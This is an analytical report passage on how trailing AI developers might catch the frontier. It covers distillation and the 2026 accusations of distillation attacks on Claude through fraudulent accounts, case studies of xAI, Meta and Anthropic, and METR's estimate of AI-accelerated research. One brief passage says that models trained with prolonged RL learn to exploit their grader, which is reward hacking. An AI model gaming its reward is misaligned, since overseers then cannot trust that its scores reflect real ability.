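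| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scored about nine-tenths as high as its teacher on each test. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size by RL alone, and that model reached only 47.0% on AIME. For a small model, then, training on a stronger model's outputs worked much better than RL alone.

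The gains vary by test, however. Epoch AI calculates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed severalfold for GPQA but by a factor of hundreds or more for MATH, so an outsider that looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate the benefit. For a broader measure, Epoch AI uses Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of the Olmo 3 recipe, so it contributed at most a sixfold reduction. OpenAI's small models provide similar evidence. They probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time.

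Epoch AI cautiously concludes that distillation reduces the compute needed across a broad range of skills several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If "several-fold" means three to five times, and methods become six times more efficient each year, distillation makes up for being seven to eleven months behind on methods. That is worth about four to six points on the ECI, which would close most of the gap for an outsider seven points behind if it wasn't already distilling. Many of today's followers may already have gained the full benefit, in which case their current scores include it.

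### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of doing so through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, mostly aimed at Claude's skill in reasoning, coding and tool use. It also said DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers, which would make Claude a source of feedback for RL as well as of text to imitate. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

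Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, that data would cost $2 million to $6 million, which is trivial compared with the cost of a training run. Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model, since Olmo 3 had only 20 billion tokens of comparable material, but he calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

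The counts then rose, and by September Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in 14 days to DeepSeek. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot that month. A joint advisory by three American agencies named six Chinese companies, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

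China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless. It argued that distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic agrees that the technique itself is legitimate but objects to its secret use without permission.

Anthropic can count requests to its own model, but it can't see how much those requests improved other developers' models. It says the progress of these developers depends in significant part on what they took from American models. It uses this claim to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported, so it has a stake in the answer. Lambert doubts that distillation is a crucial factor, and points out that a teacher model's outputs sometimes make a student model worse, for reasons that take research to work out. The published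 numbers measure how much text the followers collected, not how much they gained from it, so they can't settle the question.

### Why the student usually stays behind

A student model trained only to imitate a teacher model can become somewhat better than the teacher if it learns only from the teacher's successes. If the teacher solves a problem once in five attempts, the developer can keep the one good solution, and the student may learn to solve such problems reliably. But when the teacher never solves a problem, the student has no correct answer to copy and can't learn to solve it this way.

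The leaders can also keep outsiders from training on their best models by not releasing them. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. If a leader holds a model back for six months and an outsider then needs three months to train on its answers, the copy arrives nine months after the original, when the frontier has risen by about ten ECI points. The leaders can train new models on the outputs of their own unreleased ones immediately.

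A student model's size limits how much it can learn from its teacher. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 33.8% on GPQA, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. This limit matters less to a rich outsider, which can afford a large student, but it would first have to pay for a large pretraining run. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere. OpenAI's mini models are often weak on questions that require much factual recall.

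Distillation data is also becoming harder to get. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new measures cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. Much of the effort goes into hiding the model's reasoning, which distillers want most. In an Anthropic test described by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained only on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the reasoning lowered the student's score by nearly nine points, but the student still learned from the summaries.

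An outsider blocked by one leading developer can try another. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's cyber skills and moved to older or less protected models. Lambert thinks distillation is almost impossible to block completely as long as developers sell access to their best models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expects companies that depend on distillation to lose abilities as defences improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That overstates the danger to these companies, because they keep what their models have already learned, but each new generation would get less help than the last.

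A company with a reputation and assets to protect may not want to break the leaders' terms. It can distil from open-weight models instead. DeepSeek allows this for R1, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its full token probabilities. But the best open-weight models are well behind the leaders' models, so they are weaker teacher models.

### Going beyond the teacher

A student could still catch up by distillation and then improve by RL, as has happened on a small scale. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey from May 2025, lists several teams that took DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models and trained them further with RL. On AIME, the 1.5-billion-parameter student's score rose from 28.9% to 43.1%, the 7-billion one's from 55.5% to 69.8%, and the 32-billion one's from 72.6% to 79.7%, nearly matching R1's 79.8%.

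That result is impressive for a much smaller model, but AIME has only 30 problems a year, and competition mathematics is about the easiest subject to grade automatically. The score of the teacher model, R1, also didn't change while the other teams worked, whereas an outsider chasing Claude or GPT has to match models that are still improving through RL.

Lambert thinks followers who distil from the leaders' models could overtake them, though he considers this unlikely. He cites Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which overtook the larger Opus model, and attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus. The example is less encouraging for an outsider, because Anthropic owned both models and could train Sonnet with everything it knew.

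RL also brings back most of the costs that distillation avoided, because the student has to generate its own attempts and can't use the teacher's. Guo and colleagues say the developer must supply hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough computing power. For tasks such as writing, where no reliable check exists, they ran RL for only a few hundred steps, because the model would otherwise learn to exploit the grader. They conclude that going further than distillation allows may take stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

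In the catch-up formula, g / (u − v), distillation mainly reduces g, the initial gap, and can do so cheaply and within months. Once the gap is small, further distillation adds little, and u depends on how fast the outsider can improve a model with its own RL. To pass the leaders, the outsider then needs more computing power, better methods or better tasks than they have, and the leaders start with models they haven't yet released.

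## What happened to firms that started behind: SpaceX, Meta and Anthropic

Three firms that started behind have tried to catch up with the leading developers, each with a different advantage. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, built data centres unusually fast. Meta had chips and cash, and spent heavily on hiring. Anthropic started with little money, but its founders had helped build OpenAI's models. Only Anthropic has clearly succeeded, and its computing budget was less than half of OpenAI's until the end of 2025.

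### SpaceX started with chips

Musk set up xAI in 2023 with a small group of researchers, most of them from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. The company released its first model, Grok-1, that November, took over the social network X in March 2025 and became part of SpaceX in February 2026.

SpaceX makes the outsider's argument in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. It believes that the main limits on AI's growth are chip factories, data centres and electricity, and that the future of AI will be "determined by the control of the physical stack".

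Its spending followed that belief. Research and development in the AI division, which includes X, cost $186 million in 2023, $1.2 billion in 2024 and $5.1 billion in 2025. Computing accounted for about 80% of the increase in 2025, and staff and overheads accounted for the rest. The division's capital spending was $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Capital spending reached $16.4 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

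xAI used this money to get chips running quickly. It finished the first part of Colossus in 122 days, inside an existing factory building, and had the first part of Colossus II running in 91 days. SpaceX says a 100-megawatt data centre on an empty site usually takes about two years to build. Even so, at the end of 2025 xAI was using just over a third as much computing power as OpenAI.

Having a rich parent company also made xAI's borrowing cheaper. Some of xAI's debt carried 12.5% interest, compared with the 5.75% to 8.5% that lenders charged on Anthropic's chip deal. In March 2026 SpaceX replaced that debt and several other loans with a $20 billion loan at 0.75 to 1.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate. Wealth can therefore save a challenger more on borrowing than the Anthropic deal suggests, at least if the challenger has no fast-growing revenue to show lenders.

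### How close Grok came

Grok 3 and Grok 4, both from 2025, probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. That was enough to put Grok 4 first on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out in July 2025, but OpenAI's GPT-5 passed it about a month later. As of June 2026, no Grok model had ever held the record on Epoch AI's index.

The next model to come close was Grok 4.5, a year later. It fell just short of the leading models on the tests SpaceX published in July 2026, according to Wheatley (2026), *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI*. Musk called it "roughly comparable" to Claude Opus 4.7, but faster and cheaper.

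Grok 4.6 followed five weeks later. It scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one point behind Claude Fable 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). SpaceX trained it for longer than Grok 4.5, partly on AI-generated data meant to improve its reasoning, and added engineering data. SpaceX also used Grok 4.5 to improve the supervised fine-tuning stage. Grok 4.6 beat Claude Fable 5 on three of nine other tests that SpaceX chose.

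Grok 4.6 did even better on a separate Artificial Analysis index for agents, which are models that use tools to complete multi-step tasks. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) gives Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 a score of 59 each, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Grok was probably weaker than those results suggest. On Epoch AI's index, Grok 4.6 was one point behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 6.3 points behind Claude Fable 5, a gap of about five months at the recent rate of progress. A month after Grok 4.6 tied with Claude Opus 5 on the agent index, Musk himself rated its successor, Grok 4.7, as roughly equal to Opus 5.0. If that was right, Grok 4.6 must have been somewhat weaker than Opus 5 in general use.

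### Forecasts that slipped

Musk has often said when Grok would overtake its rivals, so his predictions can be compared with the results. The statements below come from Axios, from IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) and from two Chinese reports, IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) and 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026).

| Date | What Musk said | What had happened by early December 2026 |
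|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Grok 5 would be the smartest AI on every measure; SpaceX planned it for early 2026 | SpaceX had not released it |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models" and arrive in three to four weeks | In September Musk rated it level with Claude Opus 5.0 and below Opus 5.1 |
| September 2026 | Grok 4.8 would be a clear improvement, and Grok 4.9 might match GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable | Several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in testing |
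| November 2026 | Grok 4.8 was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5, but Grok 5 might pass it in two or three months | Too early to tell |

The admissions deserve more weight than the forecasts because Musk had a strong incentive to praise Grok. Even a good plan can quickly go out of date. Grok 5 is at least eight months late, and at 14 points a year the frontier rises by about nine points in that time, so a model that would have led comfortably in March 2026 could trail by December.

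Part of the delay seems to come from software. According to 新智元, Musk said that SpaceX's engineers, including some who had worked on Starlink and Starship, spent six to eight months writing new programs from scratch in C and C++ for training, RL and running the models. SpaceX could put up a building full of chips in three months, but replacing the software that ran on them took at least twice as long. Grok 4.7 also had an unsolved weakness in what Musk called multimodal performance, the handling of material such as images and sound as well as text.

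Model sizes suggest that scale contributed little to Grok's progress in 2026. Musk has said that Grok 4.8 has 2.5 trillion parameters, while the base model behind Grok 3 and Grok 4 had about 3 trillion. SpaceX may have trained the newer model on more data, though, and so could still have used more compute. Grok 5 will be a better test of scale. In April Musk said that Colossus II was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he didn't say which of them would become Grok 5.

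SpaceX also paid a great deal for data. In April 2026 it agreed to supply the coding company Cursor with computing power and received an option to buy it for $60 billion in SpaceX shares. Not buying Cursor would have cost SpaceX $10 billion in fees. According to the prospectus, Cursor was attractive because it had programmers' requests, corrections and design decisions, which SpaceX expected to use in training Grok. The $60 billion price was about 3.4% of SpaceX's value at the listing price, and nearly nine times what Anthropic spent on computing in 2025. Grok 4.6 came out four months after the April agreement, so Cursor's data could have helped, but SpaceX hasn't published a comparison that would show how much.

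A shortage of chips seems to explain only part of Grok's remaining gap, because xAI and Anthropic probably had similar budgets for research computing in 2025. xAI had about half of Anthropic's total computing power at the end of the year, but Anthropic used a large part of its total to serve customers. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development that year. SpaceX's accounts imply at least $3.1 billion for its AI division, although X's own research may have used some of this. SpaceX also owned most of its chips, so it didn't have to pay a cloud company's profit margin.

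The remaining explanations are that xAI had poorer methods and started later. Anthropic had two more years of experience, and in 2024 it was already spending more on computing than xAI spent on all its research. Nobody can separate these two causes using the public record, and they may be the same thing, since developers acquire good methods largely through experience.

### Why SpaceX rents its data centres to Anthropic

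In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips in Colossus and Colossus II to Anthropic. Anthropic pays a lower rate for the first two months, then $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. After the first three months, either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. If it runs the full term, SpaceX will receive more than $40 billion, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026).

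Renting out chips is a strange choice for a challenger that believes computing power decides who leads. The rent is about $5.30 per chip per hour, compared with $2 to $3 for an H100. Some of the chips may be newer and faster, but Epoch AI also thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. So the chips seem to have been worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX. If another 325,000 chips could have put Grok in front, SpaceX, which had just offered $60 billion for Cursor, would have given up a lot by renting them out for $15 billion a year.

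A more favourable reading is that SpaceX is renting out chips it doesn't need yet and will take them back when it does. SpaceX was expanding Colossus II to a target of around 1.4 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and the rent helps to pay for that. At the full rate, Anthropic's payments for the third quarter were $3.75 billion, which was about half of the AI division's revenue of $7.56 billion and would cover almost a quarter of its capital spending. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that Google also leases capacity from SpaceX.

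SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that it had enough capacity both to fulfil the agreement and to train and run its own models. This is not neutral evidence, because a company about to sell shares wants to look well supplied. But on either reading, a shortage of chips was not holding Grok back in May 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the prospectus's claim that the main constraints are physical.

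The deal also helped Anthropic, one of the leading developers. Tom Brown, who runs its computing, wrote that Colossus would run models for customers. That frees more of Anthropic's other chips for research. The rent would make up more than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter, so the deal was a large part of its expansion. SpaceX had solved the problem of building quickly, but its competitor Anthropic made the largest gains in models as a result.

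SpaceX has the unusual power to give notice and recover the chips within three months, which would move capacity from Anthropic to Grok. It would lose $15 billion a year in rent, so this makes sense only if SpaceX has a training method good enough to use the chips well.

### Meta tried to hire its way back

Meta's trouble in 2025 was its disappointing open-weight model Llama 4, released that April, rather than a lack of chips. At the end of the year, Meta owned more computing power than OpenAI was using, although much of it ran Meta's social networks. Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that critics accused Meta of gaming a leaderboard to make one of its models look better, and that Meta delayed its new flagship model.

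Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by trying to buy know-how. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI effort. Zuckerberg also wrote to hundreds of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs, and offered some hundreds of millions of dollars to join a new team of about 50.

Those offers are modest compared with the price of chips. If all 50 people received $200 million each, the total would be $10 billion, probably spread over several years. Renting a million H100-equivalents costs about twice that every year. A firm that already has the chips but lacks the methods to use them well can justify very high pay.

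Yet some candidates refused. According to the same report, they worried about Meta's repeated reorganisations and about who was in charge of what, and some found Zuckerberg's goal of "superintelligence" too vague. Stratechery was also concerned that Meta lacked direction in AI. The new strategy also caused problems inside the company. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had clashed with its leaders over research direction and was leaving by November 2025 to start a company.

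Meta's results took about a year to appear. In July 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 was about eight points, or roughly seven months, behind Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index. In September, about fifteen months after the hiring drive began, Muse Spark 1.3 passed every Google model on the Artificial Analysis index, but Google was ahead of Meta again by late October. Meta never passed OpenAI or Anthropic, and an employee told Axios in August that the company still felt behind them in both its models and their development.

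It is hard to say how much of this progress came from the new staff, because Meta changed several other things at the same time. Epoch AI describes Meta as turning sharply towards frontier AI in late 2025, when Zuckerberg promised the new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute" and Meta signed large deals to rent computing power from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The new researchers therefore probably had many more chips than the Llama 4 team. Meta's stake in Scale AI may also have helped with data.

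Meta overtook Google partly because of Google's own problems. Axios reported that Google had lost some of its best AI researchers, including its chief scientist, and had run into trouble with its flagship model. A challenger can rise in the ranking because a leader falls back, so the gap between Meta and Anthropic is a better measure of Meta's progress than its rank.

On the other hand, Meta may not have tried for the highest score. Its 2026 models compete largely on price, and one, Muse Glimmer, is small enough to run on a laptop. Muse Spark 1.1 cost about a tenth as much per task as Claude Fable 5. A larger, more expensive model from the same team might have come closer to the leaders. Meta's record suggests that a rich company with plenty of chips can recover from a failed model in little more than a year, but it doesn't show that hiring alone can take such a company past the leaders.

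### Anthropic started with the know-how

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. The founders included Tom Brown, lead author of the paper on GPT-3, then the best-known language model, and Jared Kaplan, who had led the influential 2020 study of how models improve with compute. They and their colleagues already knew what OpenAI was doing because they had worked on it themselves.

Anthropic's computing budget was small compared with its rivals'. It spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and about $6.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI reports that its cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. These figures imply that Anthropic had spent a total of about $10 billion by the end of 2025. SpaceX's AI division put more than that into capital spending in 2025 alone.

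Anthropic's route to first place was not smooth, as scores on its own capability index and Epoch AI's show.

| Date | Anthropic's model | OpenAI's model | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 130 | GPT-4o: 127 | 3 points |
| April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 140 | o3: 149 | −9 points |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5: 162.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro: 161.7 | 0.8 points |

The first two rows use Anthropic's index. The last uses Epoch AI's, which has the same starting point but may differ elsewhere. The lead in the last row is also too small to mean much by itself, although Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by three points on the Artificial Analysis index in November.

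Anthropic passed OpenAI about three years after it was founded, then fell roughly eight months behind when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. It fell behind because it was late with a method. Its founders knew OpenAI first-hand, but what they had learned there by 2021 didn't include the reasoning methods of 2024. Anthropic recovered even though its computing budget was still less than half of OpenAI's.

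Anthropic kept up with OpenAI even though its R&D computing in 2025 was only about 46% of OpenAI's. By Greenblatt's formula for research progress, it would have needed about 1.9 times OpenAI's research labour to improve its methods equally fast. Anthropic is unlikely to have had nearly twice as many researchers, so either its people and coding agents were much more productive or it chose better problems. The formula is only a rough guide, and OpenAI may also have wasted some of its advantage, since its pretraining loss barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

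Choosing the right problem mattered. Anthropic concentrated on programming and on agents that carry out long tasks, and demand for both grew enormously. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose tenfold in 2025, to $9 billion, and then to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Its good models attracted customers, and it used much of the revenue from them to rent chips. Its reported spending on computing doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter to about $6 billion in the second, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third.

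Computing power may have been necessary for Anthropic's lead in late 2026, because the company firmly took first place only when its computing power had grown close to OpenAI's. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic's electricity capacity was already about 70% of its own at the end of 2025, a much higher ratio than that of their bills for the year. But computing power can't explain how Anthropic remained competitive during 2024 and 2025, when several richer companies did not.

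Money was necessary too, and much of it came from rich outsiders. Google and Amazon both invested heavily in Anthropic, and in November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia announced $15 billion more, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*. Amazon never built a leading model of its own, but it owns part of Anthropic, which did. For an investor who wants a share of the profits, financing a strong team has worked better than competing with one. Financing is less useful to an outsider that wants control, since Anthropic's investors don't decide how it trains its models or who may use them.

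### Was Anthropic really an outsider?

Anthropic had less money than the leading developers, but its team had insider knowledge. Its success shows that a challenger can overtake the leader with less than half the leader's computing budget. It doesn't show that a company without such a team could do the same with more money.

Hiring people from a leading lab is not enough either. xAI began with researchers from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, and Meta recruited heavily from the leading labs, yet neither has matched Anthropic. One possible reason is that Anthropic's founders had already trained large models together and brought shared habits and judgements, while xAI and Meta assembled their teams from people who had worked in different places on different code. This would fit the idea that much of a developer's know-how belongs to the group. But this is a guess based on one successful team, and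 Anthropic may have had better people or better luck.

A firm's founding date matters at least as much. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost millions of dollars on the chips of 2020 and would cost well under a million on H100s at today's rental prices. A start-up founded in 2021 could therefore afford to work at nearly the same scale as the leader and grow with the field from there. By the estimates for late 2026, a newcomer needs $11 billion to $20 billion a year to match a leader's research, even if it copies well. A team leaving OpenAI today would know more than Anthropic's founders did in 2021, but it would need thousands of times as much money to use that knowledge.

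### Researchers without chips, and chips without a leading model

Start-ups led by well-known researchers come close to testing whether know-how is enough without large numbers of chips. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, which had raised more than $1 billion by late 2025. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab. A billion dollars rents only 38,000 to 57,000 H100s for a year, 2% to 3% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. When these companies were young, Axios predicted that even the smartest approach would fail without billions of dollars of infrastructure. None of them had held the record on Epoch AI's index by June 2026. However, many such start-ups don't aim at general capability. Periodic Labs, for example, works on AI for science. The start-ups' results so far are better evidence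 of the limits of know-how without chips than of the quality of their founders' ideas.

However, a start-up like this could give a rich outsider the research team it lacks. Meta seems to have reasoned this way. Zuckerberg discussed buying at least one start-up, and Daniel Gross, who had co-founded Safe Superintelligence with Sutskever, joined Meta's new team. Unlike hiring individuals, buying a whole company would keep a group of researchers together, provided they agree to stay.

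Amazon is in the opposite position, with abundant chips and cash but no leading model. In mid-2025 Stratechery rated its infrastructure as good and its own models as poor. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a downloadable-weights model it offers as an American alternative to Chinese models. Amazon's lack of a leading model is only weak evidence that heavy spending can't produce one, because the company has never had to commit fully to building its own. It earns money by renting chips to Anthropic and gains from its stake when Anthropic does well.

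### What three cases can prove

The table compares the three main challengers. The spending figures measure different things, since SpaceX and Meta mostly own their chips and Anthropic mostly rents them.

| Firm | Spending | Know-how at the start | Time taken | Best result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | $8.8 billion on AI research and development from 2023 to March 2026; AI capital spending of $12.7 billion in 2025 alone | Researchers hired from several leading labs | Three years from founding to Grok 4.6 | Level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one index, about five months behind the leaders on another |
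| Meta | $14.3 billion for its stake in Scale AI, very high pay, and about 1 million H100-equivalents for its AI lab | An experienced lab with a failed model, then new recruits | About fifteen months from the start of the hiring drive | Ahead of Google for some weeks; behind OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Anthropic | About $10 billion on computing to the end of 2025 | A team that had built OpenAI's models | Three years to pass OpenAI once, five to lead in late 2026 | First on both indexes |

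Among these three firms, success correlates more closely with initial know-how than with spending. But it also correlates with founding date, the choice of programming as a market and the number of reorganisations, and three cases are too few to separate these possible causes. The cases also aren't independent, because the firms recruited from the same few labs and one now runs its models on another's chips.

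The success rate is just as uncertain. If every well-funded challenger had only a 10% chance of reaching the front, at least one of three would still succeed 27% of the time. If the chance were 70%, no more than one of three would succeed 22% of the time. One success in three attempts is therefore unsurprising whether overtaking the leaders is very hard or fairly easy.

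## Whether the lead widens by itself

Anthropic caught up with OpenAI when OpenAI's pretraining was barely improving. A challenger that starts in December 2026 may find it harder to catch up, because two processes could make the leaders improve faster. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, and the leaders use their best models to do research on the next ones. Both processes raise v, the leaders' yearly gain in the catch-up formula. If these processes are strong enough, the argument's fourth premise fails, because the leaders get too far ahead to catch while the outsider is still building.

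### Revenue that pays for chips

The table shows Anthropic's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The July figure comes from one anonymous source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The October figure comes from a stock market filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

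| Date | Annualised revenue | Average monthly growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | |
| End of March 2026 | $30 billion | 49% |
| End of July 2026 | over $65 billion | about 21% |
| End of October 2026 | about $81 billion | about 8% |

Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter and made a profit on an adjusted basis, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). Its revenue covered its entire computing bill for the quarter, which was nearly $10 billion including research.

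But the cycle is slowing. Revenue growth of 8% a month is about 2.4-fold a year, while Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold. If both rates continued, computing would take up all of Anthropic's revenue within about a year, and lenders or shareholders would have to pay for any further acceleration. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that the company's filing warns of a possible sharp slowdown in growth. Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, more than it currently earns. The contracts keep those chips from outsiders, but some could return to the market if revenue falls short.

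OpenAI has already had a disappointment of this kind. Its revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, but then levelled off. At the end of November its annualised revenue was $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). People inside the company blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2, although it ranked second on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind Anthropic's best model. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion from operations in the last quarter and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

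So a leader can lose its momentum within a couple of months. Customers evidently move their spending quickly, which is encouraging for an outsider that takes first place but bad for one that only gets close. If OpenAI didn't grow while in second place, a newcomer in fourth place probably couldn't count on sales to fund its next model.

Epoch AI's illustration of where the cycle might lead, in which two firms go from 20% of the world's computing power to about 80% within five years, is simple compounding. The two firms quadruple their capacity every year while the world's capacity triples, so their share grows by a third each year:

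share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t.

On these assumptions, everybody else would have about fifty times as many chips as today, but they would go from having four times as much computing power as the two leaders to having a quarter as much. Even an outsider that rented every remaining chip in the world would therefore have only a quarter of the two leaders' computing power.

Epoch AI calls the illustration naive and doesn't expect the growth behind it to last. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year and already takes most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies. Once the leaders use most of the world's chips, they can't grow faster than the supply. To keep quadrupling, they would need the whole industry to more than double its spending every year, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. The cycle could therefore widen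 the lead for a few years and then stall. Those years would be the hardest for an outsider with a fixed fortune, because the same money would buy a smaller share of the world's chips each year.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence on the second process comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's research between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay for the assessment, but it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion on this. METR didn't have unrestricted access to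 Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence comes from Anthropic's own index, the AECI, whose scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the evidence METR found most informative is still secret.

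Anthropic's private estimate was similar. In August the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a value above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

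Even if Anthropic's pace doubled, the pace an outsider has to beat may have risen by less. METR found only a 1.4-fold acceleration when it included models from all developers. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A third possibility is that some of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with OpenAI, which it trailed by nine points in April 2025. Catching up would raise Anthropic's rate more than the frontier's.

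An outsider seven points behind leaders who gain 14 points a year needs to gain 17.5 points a year to draw level in two years. If the leaders speed up by a factor of 1.4, the outsider needs about 23 points a year, and if they double their pace, it needs 31.5.

Public scores don't yet show the leaders pulling away. In September 2026, nearly a year into the acceleration, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6 were five to six points behind Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index. If the frontier had doubled its pace while the developers of those two models kept their old pace, they would have fallen about 14 points further behind in a year. Either these developers sped up too, perhaps by copying, or the leaders' gains are mostly in models they haven't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds some support for the second explanation, since adding Anthropic's recent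 internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz accepts that the released models alone could reflect a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace, but argues that the internal models rule this out.

METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more chips for experiments. Counting that extra research compute separately brings AI's share below half. If Tadepalli is right, an outsider has a better chance of catching up, because it can buy research compute but not a leader's unreleased models.

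### Why faster engineering gives a smaller gain

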